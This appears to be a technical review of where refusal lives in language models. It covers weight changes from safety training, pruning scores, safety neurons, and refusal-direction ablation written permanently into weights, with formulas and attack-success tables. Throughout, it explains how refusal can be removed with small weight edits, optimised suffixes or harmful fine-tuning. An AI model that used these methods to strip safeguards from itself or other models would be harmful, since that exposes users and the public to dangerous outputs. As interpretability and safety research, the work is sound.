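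Scaling the weight update beyond its trained size made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs. This is good evidence that the update itself produces the refusal behaviour.

To check the results on real models, Jain, Lubana and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. Safe and unsafe requests again formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers, and the researchers report a similar tendency in the weight changes. But the Llama comparison covers all of the alignment training, including learning to follow instructions, which the artificial models could already do before safety training began.

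### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

These studies differ on how concentrated the change is. The letter-counting model had a wrapper of a few neurons, while DPO made tiny changes throughout GPT-2. Lee, Bai and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from the KL term, which penalizes moving the model's output probabilities away from the original ones. Many preference and reinforcement-learning methods include this penalty, but ordinary fine-tuning does not.

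In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against this by comparing publicly released models before and after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while preference methods and reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. In Tulu 3, the DPO stage left 81% unchanged in the 8-billion-weight model and 95% in the 70-billion-weight model. The changed weights were scattered over nearly all the matrices, and the updates had almost full rank.

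The KL term made little difference to these numbers. A model trained with it kept 69.8% of its weights unchanged, compared with 68.8% without it. It mattered much more whether the training text was close to what the model would already have written. Supervised training on a model's own selected answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, but DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7%. The conjecture by Lee, Bai and colleagues therefore looks doubtful, although they were trying to explain something slightly different from the share of changed weights.

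A weight that looks unchanged may still have been updated, because models usually store their weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the rounded weights don't change. A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to survive rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical step is about 0.000003, so the weight would have to move in the same direction for about 26 steps before its rounded value changed. Training normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps accumulate.

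Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test designed for the 16-bit format. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity in reinforcement learning. They think the location of the visible changes is more important. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model on different data, some with different algorithms. In the layer they report, any two shared about 58% of their changed positions, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. The changes also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's largest singular values. Supervised fine-tuning targets those weights, but restricting reinforcement learning to them made it work markedly worse.

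*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of the updates it measured were in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had found updates spread evenly across layers. It also reports that separate reinforcement-learning runs didn't share update directions the way supervised runs did. This is compatible with the overlap Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weights in different directions.

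Much of this evidence comes from training on mathematics and code. If reinforcement learning on safety data behaves similarly, subtracting a base model's weights from those of the finished chat model will mostly show what supervised fine-tuning did, even when later stages contributed substantially to refusal. Later stages can also weaken refusal, as they did in Olmo 3. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests that included formatting instructions after its supervised stage but complied with them after DPO. The alignment update can therefore contain some changes that weaken refusal alongside those that strengthen it.

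### Different training methods, different mechanisms

Counting weights doesn't show whether two methods make a model refuse in the same way. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no separate reference model. The table gives the attack success rate on direct and disguised harmful requests, then the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

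| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

On a harder set of jailbreaks, both kinds of supervised model answered 35% to 48% of requests, while the ORPO models answered 3% to 22%. ORPO's advantage may come partly from its training data. ORPO trains on pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues had to build a different training set for it, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000.

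Training with reasoning changed the models' activations differently from ordinary supervised training and ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues computed the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts after each type of training. In all three models, the resulting directions for supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction for training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference peaked in the middle-to-late layers after supervised training and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

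The study also used activation patching to estimate how much each attention head and MLP block in the most important layers contributed. In Llama, the largest contributor after ordinary supervised training was one attention head, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a late MLP block, and after ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks contributed most under every method. Researchers who study only one model family could easily mistake a feature of that family for a general effect of safety training.

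The contrast between training with reasoning and the other methods is more convincing than the detailed results because it recurs across three model families. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma changed considerably for supervised training and ORPO, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. Two runs of one Gemma model gave different results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The Llama versions answered just 28.5% to 35.5% of 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, when guessing would yield 25%, so they are poor stand-ins for released chat models. Nguyen and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models on harmful examples, so the different mechanisms might still be equally easy to remove.

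### Whether a small change is a fragile one

Many researchers link how small the change is to how easily it can be undone. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back.

Part of this inference is sound. Subtracting the alignment update restores the base model, so if the base model doesn't refuse, the shortest change δ that stops refusal can't be longer than the update:

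$$\min_{\delta\,:\ \text{no refusal}} \lVert \delta \rVert \ \le\ \lVert \Delta_{\text{align}} \rVert$$

A small alignment update can therefore always be reversed by a small change to the weights, but a large update may also have a small reversal. In the three-weight model described earlier, training moved one weight by 1, but an attack of length 0.31 stopped refusal. If training had also moved 100 unrelated weights by 1 each, the update would have been about 10 units long, and the same attack would still have worked. The total size of a real alignment update is therefore a poor guide to its robustness.

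The inequality also doesn't give the number of examples an attacker needs to find a short reversal. That number depends on the slope of the training loss, and an attacker may well find a longer reversal first.

Whether a change to the weights counts as small depends on how it is measured. A vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its original and still have moved sideways by 14% of its length. An update from reinforcement learning can leave 80% of the stored weights unchanged and still have almost full rank. None of these measures captures how strongly the changed weights affect the model's behaviour.

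In the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, supervised fine-tuning generally did worse on harmful prompts than preference training, although it has been found to change more weights in other models. This suggests that changing more weights doesn't make refusal sturdier, but the evidence is limited because the comparison spans different models and the study didn't test harmful fine-tuning. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on the same data and model, and attributed the loss of safety partly to how the objective structures the learning signal.

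In the plot-twist experiment, the fine-tuned model relearned twists faster than the control because it had kept much of the ability to write them. This seems to explain the result better than the size of the weight change does, since the model would also have relearned faster if suppressing twists had changed many weights, as long as the ability remained. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples is similar, because the model already has most of the relevant knowledge and only has to start using it again.

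Researchers could separate the two explanations by training several copies of a model to refuse equally well through weight updates of different sizes, then fine-tuning them all on the same harmful examples. Jain, Lubana and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they enlarged an existing update, but they tested the result only against jailbreaks.

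## Which weights refusal depends on

The weight difference does not reveal weights that refusal depends on but safety training left unchanged. Pruning, a form of ablation that sets individual weights to zero, can find those weights too. Developers normally use it to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. If the pruned model stops refusing but can still do other things, then refusal needed at least some of the removed weights.

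### How to score a weight for pruning

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used pruning to look for the weights behind refusal in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2-Chat. Nobody can try every possible set of weights, so they gave each weight an importance score called SNIP, which other researchers had developed for compressing networks:

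$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\bigl|\,W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} L(x)\,\bigr|$$

Here D is a calibration set of 128 harmful requests paired with refusals that Llama 2-Chat wrote. L(x) is the loss, which is low when the model assigns the refusal a high probability. The gradient ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to one weight. Multiplying the slope by the weight's value estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero.

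The SNIP formula uses the weight itself, not the amount by which safety training changed it. Suppose training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and another from 0 to 0.05, and the slopes are now 2 and 4. The SNIP scores are 1.04 and 0.20, so the first weight looks about five times as important. If the formula used the training changes instead, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.20, and the second weight would score higher. Refusal may depend heavily on the first weight even though safety training barely changed it.

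The score is an estimate. It assumes that the slope stays the same as a weight is reduced to zero, and it treats each weight separately, although pruning removes millions at once. If two parts of the model can each produce a refusal alone, both may get low scores. A more direct test is to delete the chosen weights and count how often the model still refuses.

### Subtracting the weights that everything uses

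When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, the 7B model stopped refusing but also lost most of its language ability. Its average accuracy on six reading and reasoning tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tasks offer two answers and three generally offer four. The researchers also identified refusals by pattern matching, so gibberish without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack.

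They therefore made a second calibration set of ordinary instructions and answers, leaving out anything related to safety, and scored every weight on that as well. For each row of each matrix, they took the top q% of weights by safety score and removed from the list any that were also in the top p% by general usefulness, or utility:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) - S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

They deleted the remaining weights and tested the model on 100 new harmful requests from the same collection. Besides the standard test, they tried two attacks without the system prompt. One appended text that an algorithm had optimised to prevent refusals. The other sampled five replies and succeeded if any was not a refusal.

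| Llama 2-Chat model and part removed | Standard prompts | Optimised suffix | Repeated sampling | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 7B, 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 13B, 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 13B, 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Removing under 3% of the weights was thus enough to raise attack success on plain requests from zero to above 0.9. With under 1% removed, the models still refused most plain requests, but nearly every attack succeeded. The 13B result is more striking because the optimised suffixes had never worked on the original 13B model, whereas the original 7B model was already somewhat vulnerable to them.

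Wei and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is true of the smaller removals. But at an accuracy of 0.51, the 7B model had lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Although 2.41% is a small share of a 7B model's weights, it is still more than 150 million of them, so the mechanism is hardly small.

### The same test on ranks

A set of individual weights is not the only thing one can remove. Wei and colleagues also removed directions from each matrix's output, using a method they call ActSVD. They recorded the activations X entering a matrix W while the model processed refusals, and applied singular value decomposition to the outputs WX. This gives the output directions that the matrix uses most when the model refuses. They did the same for ordinary answers, and then subtracted

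$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^{u})\,\Pi^{s}\,W$$

from each matrix. Πˢ keeps only the part of an output that lies along the main safety directions, and (I − Πᵘ) deletes whatever part of that lies along the main utility directions.

In two dimensions, let the main utility direction be (1, 0) and the main safety direction (0.8, 0.6). Suppose that when the model refuses, the matrix produces (4, 3), which lies along the safety direction. Πˢ leaves this output unchanged, and (I − Πᵘ) reduces it to (0, 3). Subtracting (0, 3) from the original output leaves (4, 0), which removes the part of the signal that ordinary answers don't use. If the two directions were identical, the method would remove nothing.

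In the 7B model, removing at most six of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix raised attack success on standard prompts to 0.71 and left task accuracy at 0.58. Removing up to 96 ranks gave an attack success of 0.67. Attack success was higher with the suffixes (0.97 to 1.00) and with repeated sampling (0.88 to 0.94). In the 13B model, four of the five best settings reached only 0.30 to 0.41 on standard prompts. The fifth reached 0.91, but accuracy dropped to 0.52. Refusal in these models therefore doesn't rely only on a handful of output directions that ordinary answers don't use, but it is easy to defeat once those directions are removed.

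Removing safety directions without protecting the utility ones did as much damage as removing single weights that way. Deleting just the top safety direction from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38, about chance level.

### What the overlap means

The number of weights left after the subtraction shows how much the two lists overlap. In the run that removed 2.41% of the 7B model's weights, Wei and colleagues started with the top 5% on each list. So the other 2.59%, just over half of the top safety weights, were also top utility weights. Two unrelated lists of that size would share about one in twenty of their weights. The overlap was larger in the attention blocks than in the MLP blocks.

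We would expect this if refusing relies mostly on general language abilities. To refuse, a model has to parse the request, recognise that it is harmful and compose a polite answer, and only the last two steps involve anything specific to safety. Weights that help with every reply will therefore also score high on refusals.

The 3% figure therefore measures how much of the model one can delete to break refusal while sparing certain other tasks, not how much of the model refusal needs. Refusal also needs the weights that the subtraction protected, and an attacker who changes those slightly, instead of deleting them, might stop refusals without wrecking the model. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary too, since a weight just outside the top p% for utility counts as a safety weight, and a different set of ordinary instructions would protect different weights.

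Wei and colleagues found another sign that refusal depends on fewer parts of the model than are involved in it. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Around half of the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time, and the worst was right 78% of the time, so information about harm is available nearly everywhere in the model. Yet pruning the heads with the best classifiers broke refusal less efficiently than pruning the weights left by the subtraction.

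### Neurons that restore safe behaviour

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for MLP neurons whose activations make an unsafe model safe.

The researchers started from base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on general conversations, then with DPO on examples of harmless and harmful replies. The fine-tuning method only multiplied each neuron's activation by a learned factor, so every neuron kept the same input and output weights. They then ran the models from before and after DPO on the same text and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed.

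The researchers tested the top 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, by patching activations during generation. For each new token, they ran the DPO model, copied the activations of those neurons into the earlier model, and let the earlier model choose the token. A separate reward model scored the replies for harm, with lower scores for safer ones. In Llama 2, patching lowered the average score on one test set from −2.4 to −12.0, close to the DPO model's −11.8. Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers made no difference.

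Chen, Wang and colleagues report that about 5% of the neurons can restore 90% of the safety performance. That 90% seems to be a ratio of raw scores, which is hard to interpret because zero on that scale has no special meaning. On the main test set, patching these neurons recovered 102% of DPO's improvement for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used to choose the neurons, it recovered 81%, 82% and 71%. Those are still large effects for so few neurons.

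Like other patching results, this shows that the copied activations are enough to restore safe replies, but not that they are necessary for refusal. The top neurons in Llama 2 promote food-related words, conjunctions and closing brackets, which don't make the neurons' role obvious, unlike the words promoted by the toxic neurons in GPT-2.

These neurons also overlap with those involved in general ability. Training the same models to be helpful picked out about 15,000 of the same 20,000 neurons. In all three model families, copying the helpful model's activations into the safe model at the shared neurons made it more helpful and less safe. Copying the safe model's activations into the helpful model made that model safer and less helpful. The same neurons therefore serve both purposes at different levels of activation, so even an accurate list of neurons could not separate safety from helpfulness.

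### Other slopes and other changes

Two later searches keep the basic form of the SNIP score, a slope multiplied by a change in the weight, but replace one or both factors.

| Score | Change assumed for each weight | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | It becomes zero | Loss on refusals |
| SIL | It moves as it did in a harmful fine-tune | Loss on harmful answers |
| ESI | It moves by a typical amount | A judge model's safety rating |

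In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B on 100 harmful examples in a single language, and both models became more willing to answer harmful requests in all nine languages tested. To explain this, they introduced safety information localization (SIL). Copying only the 20% of weights with the highest SIL scores from the attacked model into the original made it about as harmful as the fully attacked model.

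They then computed the top 20% of weights separately with harmful examples in five languages. For Qwen 2 attacked in English, the English list shared 90.5% of its weights with the Italian list, 71.4% with the Chinese and 61.5% with the Arabic. It shared 36.2% with a list based on harmless English instructions, and would share 20% with a random one. Some overlap is expected because all the lists come from the same attacked model and every score contains the same weight change, which presumably explains why even the harmless list's overlap is above chance. But the gap between 36% and 60–90% is hard to explain unless the attack acts on something the languages share.

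About 9% of Qwen 2's weights were on all five lists. Copying only those weights from the attacked model into the original raised the share of harmful replies to English requests from 0 to 31.7%, compared with 50.8% for the full attack. Copying the equivalent weights from Llama 3.1 into a version that other developers had adapted to Turkish raised the share of harmful replies to Turkish requests from 2.9% to 19.4%, although Turkish was not among the languages used to find the weights. This is good evidence that refusal doesn't have a separate mechanism for each language. It doesn't show that refusal would fail without these weights, which is what pruning tests, because SIL is designed to find the weights through which one particular attack works.

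Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced expected safety impact (ESI) in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* to measure safety directly instead of through the probability of a fixed refusal. They let the model answer harmful requests, had a judge model estimate the probability that each answer was safe, and computed how that estimate would respond to a change in each weight. This response can't be computed by differentiating through discrete words, so they replaced each generated word with a smooth mixture of possible words. They set the size of the change in each weight using a standard deviation computed from the model's weights.

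To test the scores, they added random noise to the top 1% of weights. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench.

| Model | Original | Noise on random weights | Noise on top SNIP weights | Noise on top ESI weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base version | 55.1% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 78.5% |

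ESI beats SNIP in every comparison, but the test favors ESI. Adding noise to weights is closer to the typical movement that ESI assumes than to the deletion whose effect SNIP estimates. ESI also doesn't exclude weights that general tasks depend on, so some of the top 1% probably matter for much more than safety.

Qi, Wu and colleagues also used the scores to choose which weights to train for safety. In three base models, they trained only the top 1% of weights on safety data, for 100 steps. Across two training sets and two test sets, this cut attack success by 66% to 93%, compared with 11% to 21% for a random 1%. On Llama 3 8B with one of the training sets, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 5.2%, while LoRA reduced it to 18.4%. Training a small, well-chosen set of weights is clearly an effective way to add refusal. But ESI picks weights where a small change can improve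 safety a lot, which are the ones that training can use most quickly, so the result is not independent evidence that existing refusals depend on those weights.

### Whether the searches find the same weights

If refusal depended on a specific set of weights, methods for locating those weights should find the same ones with different calibration data. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* by running each of several existing methods on ten sets of harmful requests, producing one list of weights per set. They measured each method's agreement as the number of weights on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means the lists are identical.

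| Method | Agreement across ten sets | After removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, a score based on weight size and input size | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons active on all harmful requests | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Largest entries in a safety-trained LoRA update | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

They could not reproduce a further method that looks for whole layers.

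Ten-way agreement is a harsh measure, because a weight has to miss only one list to count against it. Take the SNIP figure of 0.29 for the top 1% of Llama 2-Chat 7B. If a share c of each list appears on all ten, and the rest of every list is completely different, the agreement is

$$\frac{c}{c + 10(1-c)} = 0.29, \qquad c \approx 0.80$$

At the other extreme, the ten lists draw on so few weights that c is barely above 0.29. The common core could therefore be anything from 29% to 80% of each list. Even 29% is far more than chance would produce, so the lists do have a stable component. Removing the utility weights shrinks it, which suggests that much of what the lists share is general language ability. The part supposedly specific to safety depends most on the data.

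The weights a method identifies depend particularly on the topic of the calibration set. When each set covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the similarity in meaning between sets correlated with the similarity of the lists they produced, at 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda but only 0.12 to 0.28 for the neuron method. The neuron method was still sensitive to the source of the data. Adding a ninth set from one collection of requests lowered the agreement by 3.3%, while adding one from a different collection lowered it by 23.7%.

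Chen, Wang and colleagues had reported that safety neurons are stable, with over 95% overlap when they repeated the training with different random seeds. The two findings don't conflict, because changing the seed is a much smaller change than switching to different harmful requests.

Changing the weights on two different lists can also have the same effect. Li and colleagues compared which weights the lists contain, and they note that their results don't refute earlier findings from intervening on those weights. The effects seem to carry over from one dataset to another better than the lists do. Qi, Wu and colleagues chose weights with one collection of requests and broke refusals on two others, and Chen, Wang and colleagues improved safety on several test sets with neurons chosen from one. Redundancy would explain why the effects carry over even though the lists differ. If a model has many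 overlapping routes to a refusal, changing any one of many sets of weights could disrupt it. The searches for refusal neurons by Yu and colleagues are consistent with this, since they worked every time but returned sets with only 26% in common.

The choice of model makes at least as much difference. In ordinary models, Qi, Wu and colleagues found many of the top weights in the middle layers, especially in the attention matrices that determine what information passes between tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which choose a few of many alternative MLP blocks for each token, the top weights were in the MLP blocks of the late layers. Chen, Wang and colleagues looked only at MLP neurons and found the strongest ones mainly in the deep layers of Llama 2 and Mistral but in the shallower layers of Gemma. Wei and colleagues studied only Llama 2-Chat, which had unusually extensive safety training,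 and even within that family the rank method worked much less well on the larger model. The location of the important weights in one model is therefore a poor guide to their location in another, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each new model, with calibration data as varied as the requests the model is meant to refuse.

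## Refusal directions and low-rank updates

Searches for the weights behind refusal find different weights depending on the data used, but early work on activations seemed to give a much simpler answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that each of 13 chat models had one direction in its residual stream whose removal stopped the model from refusing. Adding the same direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Later studies have found more such directions, and some separate the signal for harm from the signal for refusal, but most still start from this method.

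### Finding and removing one direction

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply, where the model has read everything but written nothing. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one:

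$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

H is the set of harmful requests and S is the set of harmless ones. Averaging cancels much of what varies between requests, such as the topic, and keeps what the harmful requests share.

This produces one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on separate instructions and picked the one whose removal best suppressed refusals, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it barely affected answers to harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only represent the word "I" in "I cannot". The chosen layer was about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B and more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

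To remove a direction, they subtract from each activation the part that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h)$$

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂·h measures how much of h lies along r. If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (6, 0), then r̂·h is 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 times r̂ from h gives (3.84, −2.88), which is at right angles to r̂. The operation applies at every layer and token, so later layers cannot reintroduce the direction.

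In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1% on 100 harmful requests, and the share that a judge model rated safe from 97% to 15%. The altered model could still write a refusal sentence when a user asked for that exact sentence, so the removal had not simply blocked the words. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse a harmless request for three benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous.

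Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction from every token's activations at a single layer also stopped refusals, but it did more damage than ablation. Activations on harmless requests contain little of the direction, so the subtraction pushes them to values that rarely occur in the model. On the model's own earlier answers to harmless requests, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.441 after subtraction and to 0.213 after ablation.

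Some evidence suggests that the direction matters in ordinary use, not only when researchers edit the model. Arditi and colleagues studied a suffix, found by an optimisation algorithm, that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests. The suffix reduced activation along the direction nearly to its level for harmless requests. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction attended to the suffix instead of the request. This analysis covered only one suffix on one small model.

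### Writing the removal into the weights

A model's weights can have the same effect permanently. Everything in the residual stream gets there through a matrix that writes to it, either the one that encodes the tokens or the output matrix of an attention or MLP block. If none of these matrices can write along r̂, the stream never contains any of it. The change to each matrix is

$$W' = W - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} W)$$

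The part subtracted is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Take the small matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1), and the same r̂ as before:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & 2.40 \\ -1.08 & -1.80 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix turned the input (1, 1) into (6, 0). The edited one turns it into (3.84, −2.88), the same vector that ablation produced from (6, 0). All four entries have changed, although the change has rank one. Counting altered weights would therefore make such an edit look enormous even though its rank is tiny.

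Arditi and colleagues' edit is a rank-one change to each matrix, but not to the model as a whole. In Llama 3 8B, it changes 65 matrices, two in each of the 32 layers plus the embedding matrix. Wei and colleagues had also removed output directions from Llama 2-Chat, but they chose the directions separately for each matrix. Arditi and colleagues removed the same single direction from all the matrices, so no edited matrix could add it back.

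They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
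| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The models mostly kept their general ability. The largest loss on MMLU was 2.0 points, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a set of arithmetic problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, on which all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. This may be because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

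The Llama 2 results are hard to explain with a single refusal direction. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and with that prompt the edited 70B model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests. Its weights could no longer write to the refusal direction, so something else must have kept most of the answers harmless. The same prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models, so its wording does not fully explain the result. Llama 2 seems to have another mechanism for following a written instruction to answer safely, which the edit did not remove.

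### From one direction to several

Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and left open what the direction means. There may be more than one direction whose removal stops refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for others in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

In one study, researchers trained a refusal direction by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, instead of averaging activations. They optimized the direction so that the model would answer harmful requests when the direction was removed, refuse harmless ones when it was added, and otherwise behave as before. The resulting directions removed refusals about as well as the averaged ones and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, the loss of accuracy was 40% smaller on average.

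They then trained sets of directions at right angles to each other and required every mixture with non-negative weights to work too. These mixtures form a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as they added dimensions. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported larger cones.

A cone does not by itself prove that there are several mechanisms. Suppose that a later layer refuses whenever two entries of the stream add up to more than 1.5, and that a harmful request arrives as (1, 1). Removing the first entry leaves a sum of 1, and so does removing the second. Removing a direction at an angle θ between them leaves

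$$1 - \sin 2\theta$$

which is never above 1 for angles from 0° to 90°. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone stops refusal, yet the later layer reads only one quantity, the sum. With n entries instead of two, removing a single entry takes away only 1/n of the sum, which would also make the edges of larger cones weaker.

Perpendicular refusal directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two such directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several in each model that still worked far better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once stopped more refusals, and removing four stopped more than removing the original averaged direction.

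This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but optimisation can find effective interventions in places the model doesn't normally use, as Wang and Veitch showed for truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues tried to rule this out by searching for prompt suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions. The suffixes they found did so and produced harmful answers 36% of the time, so text can suppress the direction, though only text optimised to do so. They also generated the training targets with the original averaged direction, which may have limited how different the new directions could be.

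*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) covers eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, because the model lacks an ability, and because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet adding any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's proposed explanation is a shared core of refusal features, plus others that affect the style of the refusal.

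The best direction to remove also varies between models. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), largely by the group behind the layer-freezing experiments, compared three methods of choosing a direction in six models. At least one method clearly reduced refusals in four of the six. The averaged direction worked best in Qwen 2.5 7B and SOLAR, while the direction along which activations varied most worked best in Llama 3.1 8B. All three methods worked in an older Mistral model. Each direction was removed at only one layer, so later layers could add it back. The weaker results are therefore compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, who removed the direction throughout the model.

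### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones can't separate the detection of harm from the preparation to refuse, because the two usually occur together. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it, and showed by intervention that the two are separable. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. The same separation appears after harmful fine-tuning, when simple classifiers can still tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's activations.

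If recognising harm is a separate step, it could come from pretraining. A model trained on much of the internet could learn to distinguish texts about crime from other texts, and safety training would only need to connect that distinction to a refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested this by taking the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measuring it in the corresponding base model. It was strong for harmful instructions and weak for harmless ones, much as in the chat models.

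In their fine-tuning study, Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three base models to tell harmful from harmless prompts. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, and their safety-trained versions 0.946 to 0.976. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained, without using a language model, scored 0.834 to 0.846, so much of the separation may come from vocabulary. Base models that separate the prompts this well don't necessarily have a concept of harm that refusal could use.

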